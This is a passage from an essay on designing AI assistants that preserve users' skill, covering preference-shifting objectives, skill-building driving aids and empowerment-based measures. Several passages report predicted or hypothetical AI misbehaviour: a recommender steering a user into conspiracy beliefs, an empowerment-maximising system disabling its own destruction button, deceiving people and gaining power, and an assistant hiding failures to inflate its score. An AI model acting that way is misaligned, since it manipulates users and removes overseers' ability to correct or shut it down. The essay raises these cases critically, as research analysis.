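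For example, suppose that with a weak assistant, novices produce 5 and experts 10, and half the staff are experts, so the average is 7.5. A stronger assistant raises novices to 6 and experts to 11, but staff practise less, so only a fifth are experts and the average falls to 7. Output still rises at each skill level, so the stronger assistant would look better in a study that compared people of equal skill.

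Representing k as a single number is a simplification. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a company's design proposal with no user study, lists nine quantities, including knowledge, practical skill, judgment and well-being. Using more quantities doesn't change the structure of the game, but the designer then needs to know how much each one matters relative to the others.

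### What a reward model can't learn from single answers

The reward model in RLHF gives a number r(x, y) to an answer y in a conversation x. Suppose two people paste in the same broken program and the same request. One has debugged for twenty years and will lose nothing if the assistant fixes it. The other is a trainee who will lose a chance to practice. If the assistant gives both people the same fix, x and y are identical, so the reward model has to give that fix the same score in both cases, whatever developers train it on.

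More ratings of the same kind wouldn't add information about her later skill, but a reward model can still learn something about teaching from them. A clumsy attempt in the conversation suggests that the user is a beginner, and labellers may prefer fuller explanations for beginners. But the model then learns what labellers believe about teaching, and the labels can't correct a mistaken belief. People do make such mistakes. The students who got hints, for example, felt more independent but learned less.

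### Fix the fault or teach the programmer to find it

Suppose the programmer asks for help with a fault. If the assistant fixes it, the result is worth 10 to her. If it teaches her to find the fault herself, she finishes later and the result is worth 7. Twenty similar tasks follow, and for each there is a probability p that the AI is absent. When it is present, the work is worth the same whichever kind of help she got the first time. When it is absent, her work is worth 4 if the assistant fixed the first fault and 8 if it taught her. The gain from teaching is

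(7 − 10) + 20 × p × (8 − 4) = −3 + 80p

Teaching wins when p is above 3.75%.

| Chance that the AI is absent | Gain from teaching | Extra worth per unit of skill at which teaching breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 | 0.75 |
| 1% | −2.2 | 0.55 |
| 3.75% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +5.0 | None needed |

An assistant that counts only today's answer compares 10 with 7 and fixes the fault, whatever p is. If p is 10%, this is a mistake even for a programmer who cares only about finished work, because it leaves her 5 worse off. Counting later tasks as well corrects the mistake without giving the assistant a new aim, but the discount has to be right. If each task counts for 10% less than the one before, teaching comes out ahead only when p is above about 9.5%.

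It also needs data the developer doesn't have. The 80p in the formula comes entirely from tasks the programmer does while the assistant is absent, which don't appear in the assistant's logs. A developer who extended the horizon using its own logs would count twenty more tasks on which teaching made no difference.

If p is 1%, teaching loses by 2.2, and for someone who cares only about output that is the correct answer. Stretching the horizon beyond 75 later tasks would reverse it, but if p is zero, no horizon is long enough. The assistant will teach her then only if its objective treats her skill as worth something in itself, whether or not she ever needs it. Let w be that worth per unit of unaided skill. Teaching leaves her with 8 units and fixing with 4, so the gain from teaching becomes

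−3 + 80p + 4w

If p is 1%, teaching scores higher when w is above 0.55. A longer horizon makes the assistant better at pursuing her output, while w adds a separate goal. Someone has to set w, because better forecasts of outages can't determine what it should be.

The example makes teaching look like a smaller sacrifice than it usually is, because one lesson lasts for twenty tasks. If skill fades without practice, as it does in Caosun and Aral's model, the assistant would have to give up 3 repeatedly to keep her at 8.

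### Two people, each satisfied

The programmer is the obvious person to set w. Suppose she would give her own skill a weight of 1 on her first day. If the assistant teaches her, the weight stays at 1. If it fixes everything for her, the weight falls to 0 over the year, either because she has changed her mind for good reasons or because her wants have adapted to what is easy.

If p is 1%, someone with a weight of 1 thinks teaching is better by 1.8 (−2.2 + 4), and someone with a weight of 0 thinks fixing is better by 2.2. So both programmers are glad of the kind of help they got. If one company sold the assistant that teaches and another sold the one that fixes, each could survey its users after a year and truthfully report that they would choose the same kind of help again.

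*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives a formal model of such cases. In the usual model of a decision-making machine, the reward function is fixed. In theirs, the machine's actions can change both the world and θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how she judges outcomes. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every θ the person could end up with. The programmer's case is normatively ambiguous because her two possible selves disagree about the best kind of help.

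In their own example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates seeing more of them at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Over any period longer than two steps, the system therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

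Most people will side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. The same is true of the programmer's numbers. If her skill were neat handwriting, and she stopped caring about it after she learned to type, few people would think anything had gone wrong. The numbers are identical in both stories, so a system can't tell from them alone which version of a person to serve.

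### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might adopt when people's wants can change. The table shows each objective applied to the programmer, with p set to 1%.

| Objective | Who judges | Result for the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Her first-day self | Teach |
| Final reward | The person she becomes | Depends on how she counts skill |
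| Real-time reward | Whoever she is at each moment | Depends on how she counts skill |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the assistant | Teach, if ordinary work would have kept her interested |
| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever she is at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how her wants develop | Teach, on the same condition |
| Myopic reward | Her present self, about today's task only | Fix |
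| Privileged reward | A judge with a weight the designer thinks correct | Teach, if that weight is above 0.55 |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each comparing the assistant with having none | Either |

The two results that depend on how skill is counted come from comparing the totals of different people. Apart from what is the same on both paths, fixing yields work worth 10.8 and teaching yields work worth 8.6. If the programmer counts each unit of skill above 4 as a gain, the self who was taught scores her path at 12.6 and the self who wasn't scores hers at 10.8, so the system teaches. If she counts each unit below 8 as a loss, the taught self scores 8.6. The other self has lost four units but no longer minds, so she scores 10.8, and the system fixes. For any one person, the two ways of counting agree about which path is better. They lead to different results only because the system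 compares a total from someone who cares about skill with a total from someone who doesn't. A trainee who feels her inexperience as a shortcoming counts in the second way, and the easiest way to satisfy her is to let her stop minding.

Some of these objectives resemble existing methods, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the matches are approximate. They compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, and also to myopic reward. Recommender systems trained on clicks over time come closest to real-time reward.

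An assistant that optimizes initial reward gives the trainee the lessons she asked for, but it would hold her to that request even if her preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant serving his original ambition would still push him into poetry and keep him there. Likewise, a programmer who came to find debugging dull would have to continue her lessons.

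ParetoUD, their own proposal, lets the assistant act only in ways that every self the person could become thinks at least as good as having no assistant. Among those, it must avoid any option if another is better for some selves and worse for none. They warn that this is often so strict that the system may do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026) repeat the criticism in *Constructive Alignment*. For the programmer, though, the test is too weak. If work with the assistant is worth 10 a task and she could never do better than 8 alone, both her selves would prefer either kind of help to none. Each kind is also the best option for one of the selves, so ParetoUD rules out neither.

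Carroll and colleagues also show why a longer horizon isn't always safe. It can reveal delayed harms, such as readers losing trust after they click on clickbait. But it also gives a system time to change what people want and then benefit from the change, as with Bob. If a developer extends the horizon to capture the value of the programmer's skill but still measures success by her satisfaction, the assistant has more time to benefit from lowering her expectations.

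### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran build on this model. They accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose rules about how. Their workshop paper has no experiments. It divides a person's preferences into four layers, namely short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For the programmer these might be having the code now, getting home by six, being a good programmer, and doing honest work. The system estimates her well-being and tries to increase it, but only in ways that respect constraints the paper calls meta-preferences. There are five:

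- Inner coherence: the layers shouldn't stay in conflict.
- Reflective endorsement: the person she is at the end should approve of how things went.
- Bounded influence: the system may move her preferences only so far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system mustn't add to factual errors that shape what she wants.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

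Reflective endorsement doesn't help to choose between the programmer's two assistants, because she would approve of either one after a year of using it. Inner coherence may even favour the wrong assistant. On her first day, wanting the code now conflicts with wanting to be a good programmer. A year of lessons might reduce that conflict, but a year of finished code would remove it completely if she stopped caring about being good at programming.

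Bounded influence does better, provided the baseline is right. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and under a baseline. They cap that distance at each moment and also cap its sum over time. As written, the first cap limits how far her preferences drift from the baseline, although they describe it as a limit on speed. That is useful here because it catches slow changes too. If her weight would have stayed at 1 and instead falls steadily to 0 over 250 working days, a cap of 0.3 stops the assistant after 75 days, even though the weight falls by only 0.004 a day.

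Which assistant counts as influencing her then depends almost entirely on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention, or in education a human tutor. Compared with a year of work beside a good senior colleague, the assistant that fixes everything has lowered her weight a lot. But if the baseline is a typical office where everybody already uses such an assistant, her weight would have fallen anyway, and the assistant that teaches her is the one influencing her.

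Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from encouraging any mistaken belief she has about how much she learns from reading its code. A more active version of the rule would let the assistant correct her.

None of these rules refers directly to what she can do. Only the fifth comes close, since keeping someone's options open usually means keeping her able to use them. The model represents the world, her preferences and her beliefs, so her skill would have to be added as part of the world or as a further variable like k. Kanwal and Tran leave the caps, the baseline and the measures of distance for others to choose, and say that each choice involves a moral judgement as well as an empirical one.

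### Proximal State Nudging

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a driving system that includes the learner's skill in its objective, and tested it on people. The learner and the computer share the controls. In the ordinary version of shared control, which they call blended control, each command mixes the learner's with an expert's. When the expert's share is 80%, the car goes round the track quite well, and learners may credit themselves with what the computer did.

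Their system takes its name from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. For any situation s, such as the approach to a tight bend at a certain speed, the system estimates

learnability(s) = expected result from s with help − expected result from s alone

If the learner does about equally well either way, the situation is too easy or too hard and scores low. A large gap suggests that there is something she could learn there. The system rescales this gap to lie between 0 and 1, then compares several possible routes over the next stretch and picks the one with the highest value of

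w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. Their full algorithm also reduces the expert's share where learnability is high, so that learners can feel the effects of their own steering. If that share is normally 80% and learnability is 0.5, it drops to 40%.

Sixty people took part, mostly university students. Thirty drove a two-mile simulated racing circuit, each doing two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. Ten of them practised with the new system, ten with blended control and ten without help. The other thirty had four practice attempts at parallel parking, and afterwards also parked from an angle they had not tried before.

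On the circuit, the people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than either of the other groups. The new system's group improved theirs about five times as much as the blended-control group. Compared with the people who practised alone, the new system's group had fewer than half as many collisions in practice, and improved more in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's driving. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that people practising alone concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of driving.

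In parking, the group using the new system improved more than the other two groups, but the differences were clear mainly at the unfamiliar angle, where its gain was more than seven times that of the comparison group. During practice, people using the new system had fewer collisions than people without help, though blended control was even safer.

These results show that a system can build learners' skill by assisting them less, without leaving them to crash. They don't show how long the skill lasts, because learners took the final tests at the end of a session of about an hour. The gains are also reported as multiples, and five times a very small improvement can still be small.

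The system also had less information about each human learner than the formula suggests. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues calculated learnability in advance from other novices' driving data (50 demonstration drives for the circuit, and 272 parking attempts by 17 people) and kept it fixed, so the system pushed everyone towards situations that beginners in general can learn from. In a computer simulation of a lunar landing, by contrast, the system updated its estimates as the simulated student improved.

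They suggest extending the idea to coding, where an assistant could supply a single token (a word or part of one), a line or a whole function. The formula would need to be applied carefully there, because a modern assistant can fix faults that the programmer cannot yet understand. Suppose she faces three faults, with these invented chances of fixing each.

| Fault | Alone | With a hint | Gap with a hint | With finished code | Gap with finished code |
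|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5 | 100% | 10 |
| Middling | 40% | 80% | 40 | 100% | 60 |
| Very hard | 0% | 5% | 5 | 100% | 100 |

If "with help" means with a hint, the formula picks the middling fault, as a good teacher would. If it means with finished code, the formula picks the fault she can learn least from. Learnability measures what she could achieve with help, so the help must leave the essential part to her for the measure to track what she could learn.

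### Asking for the weight, inferring it or fixing it

A developer who wants to give skill a weight has three ways to get one, and each can go wrong.

**Asking.** The assistant could ask the programmer how much longer she would let a job take if that meant she could do the next one herself. The question has to add "even if I am always available". Otherwise her answer will include the value of being prepared for an outage, and the system will count that value twice, in 80p and in 4w. Even a careful question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's stated preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the options. The answer can also depend on when the assistant asks. The programmer would say 1 on her first day and 0 a year later if the assistant had fixed everything.

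Asking people whether a lesson was helpful is no substitute for testing what they can do. In the 2022 study of parking with a joystick, Srivastava and colleagues found that people rated practice on common component skills as more helpful than drills fitted to their own weaknesses, although the fitted drills produced somewhat larger gains on average. The fitted drills made people practise reversing, which may have been frustrating. In the final test, 53% of the people who had done these drills tried to reverse into the space, as the expert did, compared with 27% of the others.

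**Inferring.** The assistant could infer the weight from her choices. If p is 1% and she takes the finished code, her weight seems to be below 0.55. But this assumes that she knows how taking the code will affect her skill. Suppose she believes that reading finished code will leave her with 7 units of skill, when it will really leave her with 4. She would then expect a lesson to gain her one unit of skill and hardly any protection against outages, so she would turn it down unless her weight were above 2.8. If her weight were 1, she would take the code every time, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that she didn't care about her skill.

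Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that inference can fail even when the human makes no mistakes. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, only one next move makes sense for the shape she wants, while two make sense for the other shape. If the robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone, and initially assigns a probability below one-third to the shape she wants, no move of hers can stop it from building the wrong one. The problem disappears if the robot expects her to choose moves that inform it. Similarly, an assistant could treat a request for a hint as a deliberate signal that the user wants to learn, and remember it. This would not help users who never think to ask for a hint.

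A developer, school or hospital can set the weights by rule, as Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues did when they gave reward and learnability 0.5 each. A fixed weight stays the same when the user's interest fades, and people can read it and argue about it. But equal weights don't necessarily make the two terms equally important. On the circuit, the reward depended on the length of the route, so measuring the route in other units would have changed the balance between reward and learnability. In the parking study, the reward was constant, so the system always chose the most learnable position, and any positive weight on learnability would have given the same result.

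A rule can also make the assistant's behavior depend too heavily on a small difference. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the programmer's assistant would teach her if p were above 1.25% and fix every fault itself if p were below, so a slightly more reliable server could cause it to stop teaching her. The same weight would apply to both the trainee accountant and the gardener who never wanted to understand tax.

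A sensible system would infer k, the user's skill, but let her set w. Unaided tests can prove an estimate of k wrong, but no test of performance can do the same for w. The developer can instead publish a modest default for w and let the user replace it on her first day. If she gives a much lower answer a year later, the assistant can show her both answers, along with how her unaided work has changed. The formulas don't determine which answer the assistant should use, and letting her decide at that point favours her later self, whom the assistant helped to produce.

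## Aiming at people's power to act instead of their preferences

A designer who wants an assistant to value a user's skill has to find out how much that skill matters to the user, whose answer may change after a year with the assistant. Some researchers try to avoid this question by designing systems to increase how much a person's actions can affect what happens, rather than to learn what the person wants. They call this influence empowerment. Like Sen's capability set, it concerns what someone could do, whether or not she does it, but at least in its original form it doesn't need the judgement Sen's approach requires about which options are worth having.

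### Counting rooms in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. They borrowed it from communications engineering, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that a line can carry. In their version, a person's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition, which in slightly simpler symbols is

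E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is her next action or series of actions, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that she picks each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits an observer would learn about what she did by seeing the result. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the measure therefore covers only potential influence, and that a person can have a lot of it without using any.

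Suppose a woman works in a building with stiff, complicated doors, and all that matters is which room she ends up in. If each action has only one possible result, her empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different courses of events she can bring about, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

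| Situation | Rooms she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on her first day | 4 | 2 bits |
| After a year, with an assistant that opens doors | 16 | 4 bits |
| After a year, alone, having forgotten how to open most doors | 2 | 1 bit |

Unreliable actions add less to a person's empowerment. If two buttons open two doors, but each button opens the wrong door 10% of the time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If each button opens a door at random, her empowerment is zero.

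Her empowerment has doubled when measured with the assistant present, but halved without it. A system that maximised the usual measure would keep opening doors and record steady progress. A designer who cares about unaided skill has to measure empowerment without the assistant.

Even that may not be enough, because the formula counts every action physically open to her, including any she has forgotten how to take. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on what her actions would do, from subjective empowerment, which depends on what she believes they would do. If she forgets that lifting the handle frees the door, her subjective empowerment falls, but her objective empowerment stays at 2 bits. Similarly, a novice programmer and an expert have the same objective empowerment at the keyboard, because both can press any sequence of keys, including the one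 that fixes the fault. To get 1 bit in the last row, the designer has to count only the actions the woman knows how to take. That means estimating her skill, the same hidden state that value learning has to estimate.

### Estimating empowerment without inferring rewards

Exact empowerment is very hard to compute outside small examples. "AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" (Yuqing Du and colleagues, 2020) used a rough substitute. The program simulated a person moving at random many times from the current situation and measured how widely her end points varied. If moving a block out of her way spread the end points further apart, that counted in favor of moving it. This worked well on a small grid with two movable blocks.

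Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed both the measure and the way of estimating it. Their "effective empowerment" drops the maximum and uses the actions the person actually tends to take:

effective empowerment = E[ I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + … ]

Each I is the mutual information between her action at that moment and a state some way into the future, and γ gives later moments less weight. If she visits her four rooms equally often, a single choice of room carries 2 bits, as before. If she goes to one room half the time, another a quarter of the time and the last two an eighth each, it carries 1.75 bits. If she always goes to the kitchen, it carries none, however many rooms are open to her. The change makes the measure easier to estimate, because the system only needs data on how people behave, not on how they could behave. But it also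 gives people with settled habits a low score.

Neural networks estimate it by learning to predict the future both with and without taking the person's latest action into account. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions. For example, if turning left doubles the person's chance of reaching the kitchen, and she turns left and gets there, the reward is 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues first tried their method on AvE's grid. With two blocks, their method and AvE ended up doing about equally well, but with more blocks AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. The scores below are for an assistant working with a simulated cook.

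| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's rewards | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen. But the comparison with inferring rewards is a weak test, because that method hardly beat a random assistant in one kitchen and lost to it in the other two. A better version might have done much better. In one game, the empowerment assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. It followed the cook's lead even though a different pot was nearly full and finishing that one looked quicker.

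Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. Under their assumptions, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so high empowerment guarantees some reward. The proof requires a long enough time horizon, and it assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that the person's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals aren't spread evenly, and the guarantee applies only to the average over all the goals a person might have had. It therefore guarantees little for the woman who only ever wants the kitchen.

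### Writing only the predictable part

Ellis and colleagues brought the idea to language models that suggest code while someone types. They start from a familiar annoyance. The assistant suggests a long block of code, the programmer accepts it, and she then has to repair the one wrong assumption in it. Their method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where a decision begins:

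1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the next token is, then the next two together, then the next three, and so on.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total likelihood is above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the designer chooses.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the model gives the next four tokens likelihoods of 98%, 95%, 90% and 60%. The first three together have a likelihood of 84%, and all four together have 50%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

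Predictability matters for empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than it contains. If what the programmer will type next is easy to predict, typing it gives her almost no influence over how the program turns out. The assistant writes the predictable parts so that she can type where the program could go in different directions. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate rough because it is an upper limit based on a single sample. Its practical advantage is that it can be computed from text without any ratings.

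They trained three small assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the solutions and then played the programmer in the main test, which used 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Gemma could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. It solved 17% to 18% of the problems with assistants trained by Empower, and 7% to 10% with the best alternative training method for each assistant. In the paper's summary, they report an average improvement of 192% over a baseline, but in the detailed results only the assistant based on Llama improved by close to that much. They also don't report how many problems Gemma solved alone, so the results show that Empower is better than other ways of training an assistant, but not that having an assistant is better than having none.

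Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens at a time.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
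| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

All the differences that Ellis and colleagues tested were statistically significant except the one in relevance. People evidently like an assistant that interrupts and guesses less. Ellis and colleagues therefore judged the result largely by what people preferred, even though they had removed human preferences from the training. Nobody worked alone again after using the assistants, so the study can't show whether either one affected skill.

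Empower may divide the work badly for a trainee. A language model trained on millions of programs can predict code that a beginner is still learning to write. It can also predict the standard repair for a common fault, so the assistant would supply it. The assistant's behavior also depends heavily on the threshold η, which was 0.32 in the benchmark, a likelihood of about 80% by the paper's formula. In the user study it was 4, or about 6%, so the assistant that people liked could finish a passage that was quite unlikely according to its own model.

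### A measure built on possible goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham published in August 2026, begins by criticizing channel capacity for having no clear connection to attaining goals. Their measure includes goals but doesn't require the machine to identify which goal anyone has. A goal is any condition of the world that someone might want, such as being in the kitchen. The list of goals must be broad enough that every possible state of the world fulfils at least one.

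For each goal g, the machine estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is then

I = log₂[ C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + … ]

If she can be sure of attaining any one of four goals, her power is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment in the rooms example. The exponent ζ, which has to be above 1, gives extra weight to goals she can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, two goals she can attain for certain give her 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give her 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. They derive the formula from conditions that they think any such measure should meet, for example that adding an unattainable goal should not change her power.

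C(g) depends on how she would really behave, including her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do. This solves the problem of the locks, because if she has forgotten how to open a door, her chance of getting into the room falls, and so does her power. It also means that having more options can reduce her power. Suppose she sometimes slips when choosing from a menu, so that she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one.

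| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Empowerment | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 bit | 0.6 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 16 | 33% | 4.0 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 64 | 10% | 6.0 bits | −0.5 bits |

A system maximising empowerment would offer her as many options as it could, whereas one maximising individual power would stop at about six. It could also make her better at choosing. If practice raised the figure of 7.4 to about 20, the menu of 16 would give her 2.4 bits instead of 0.8. Teaching someone can therefore increase her power in this framework. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach useful skills, but they haven't proved that it would.

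To combine people, they use

P = −log₂[ 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … ]

where ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with least power. Let ξ be 1, and suppose a user and her colleague have 2 bits each, so that P is 1. If an assistant raises the user to 4 bits and the colleague drops to 1, their combined bits rise from four to five, but P falls to 0.83. Raising the user to 10 bits, or to a thousand, would never bring P back to 1. With ξ at 2, taking someone's last bit outweighs any gain to three other people who had 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

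They then add up P over future moments, penalising uncertainty and swings over time. The machine takes higher-scoring actions more often, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that maximised it fully might sacrifice them.

The basic version gives the machine no particular reason to avoid making people dependent on it. To address this, Heitzig and Potham propose in an appendix that the machine plan as though it might break down at any step. In the building example, the assistant can keep opening doors, which gives the woman 16 rooms while it works and 2 when it doesn't, or spend the time teaching her until she can reach 8 rooms alone. Measured by average bits, teaching is better only if the chance of a breakdown is above 33%. Under their way of handling uncertainty, with its weights set to 1, the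 threshold drops to 14%. The designer's attitude to risk therefore matters as much as the assistant's reliability.

### How such a system would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out several consequences mathematically. They report no experiments, so these are predictions about idealised systems.

The system would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers the value of success by 1%. If the system obeys at once, her chance of getting what she wanted, discounted for delay, is 0.89. If it checks once, the chance is 0.96. A second check isn't worth the extra delay. The system does eventually obey, because a person whose orders never take effect can't attain her goals.

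It would also commit in advance to how it will respond, since people can plan better around a machine they can predict. A system maximising channel capacity would have no reason to do either, because the formula doesn't include human error or human beliefs.

Other predictions are less welcome. The system would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power. In one numerical example, where its help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it leaves the pause button working only if it predicts that she will press it less than about one time in eleven. Heitzig and Potham also think it might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would lead them to cooperate badly. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

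### When more power is the wrong aim

Many of the things people want most reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having a child for that reason. A measure that looked further ahead, or that included raising a family among the possible goals, would count something in favour of having the child, but the assistant would still be comparing numbers of options when the couple had already decided. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power, every extra person adds a positive amount inside the brackets, so a birth directly lowers P, however much power the child has. They acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise at large scale.

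Channel capacity also counts options nobody wants as fully as any others. A phone with 256 wallpapers gives its owner 8 bits of choice, while a decision between four careers gives her 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this effect has no upper limit, so an assistant maximising empowerment may choose an interface that controls any number of irrelevant details over one that lets the person attain every goal she might have. Their simulations of random environments left out this kind of case. In those simulations, empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure were correlated, but the scores they compared ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

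Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also considered linking actions to goals by measuring how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This measure can be at its highest even when nobody attains their goal. If a lift is miswired so that each button leads to a different wrong floor, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell where every passenger wanted to go, although none of them gets there. Only a measure of whether people attain their goals detects the fault. But that measure depends on its list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system might game it by influencing what goes on the list.

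Helping one person can also take power from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each kept trying to reach places on the grid, while the assistant worked only for the user. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with this assistant than with one that acted at random.

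| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stopped on the place the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, which the assistant never moved because doing so wouldn't help the user. The last row suggests that inferring goals can be far worse for other people than maximising empowerment. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant left the bystander unable to move because it treated his movements as noise. The percentages measure how often he lost power, not how much, and we can't infer from a toy grid how common such losses are in an office.

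Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, this one increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did significantly worse. The equal weights were also arbitrary, and an assistant with many bystanders would need information about what each of them can do. Heitzig and Potham's formula instead gives more weight to whoever has the least power, but it requires even more information about everyone affected.

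Finally, a system can improve its score by changing what it observes. Myers and colleagues warn that this can happen when an assistant can restrict the information in its own observations. In the earlier example, two buttons open the wrong door 10% of the time. If the assistant stops recording those occasions, its estimate of the person's empowerment rises from 0.53 bits to 1 bit, even though the buttons are no more reliable. Keeping the measurements outside the assistant's control would prevent this particular problem, but it would still require observing people's actions, which some of them may not want.

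### Does this avoid paternalism?

This approach has a clear advantage over serving preferences, because a good estimate of a programmer's power without the assistant will fall as her skill does, even if she has stopped caring about debugging. The system also doesn't have to decide which career or way of life would be best for her.

Someone still has to decide what counts as power. If the list of goals includes eight kinds of coffee but only one way of leaving a job, having all eight coffees available adds more to a person's calculated power than being free to resign. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every state of the world as a possible goal instead. The result then depends on how finely the machine's model divides the world into states. The designer chooses that too, along with the value of ζ, the weight on the least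 powerful, and whether to calculate power with the assistant present or absent.

These choices can override what a person wants. The gardener, for example, just wants her tax return done. If the designer calculates her power with the assistant absent, the system has a reason to teach her about tax anyway, because the calculation ignores her lack of interest. A system that disables its own off switch because people are better off with it running is a much more extreme case, and is paternalistic by almost any definition.

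So the approach mostly moves paternalism from the treatment of each user to the choice of measure. That is some improvement, since a company can publish its formula and critics can object before anyone uses the product. But few users would recognise that choosing an exponent in the formula is a decision about their lives.

Heitzig and Potham mention two ways of giving people's own goals more influence. The machine could form beliefs about what someone wants and give those goals more weight in the sum. Or it could treat power as a limit instead of something to maximise, and do what its user asks as long as people's long-run power doesn't fall. The limit resembles the weak form of a capability aim. The machine could give the gardener her tax return and leave her alone, as long as she could do at least as much afterwards as before.

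To protect the programmer's skill, the limit would have to cover her own power without the assistant, because everyone's total power could stay level while her skill disappeared. A strict limit would also stop her from knowingly giving up a skill she no longer wants, so she would need to be able to waive it. Her preferences would then matter again, but only for deciding about a specific loss that the system has measured and shown to her.

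## Building the aim into an assistant and checking the result

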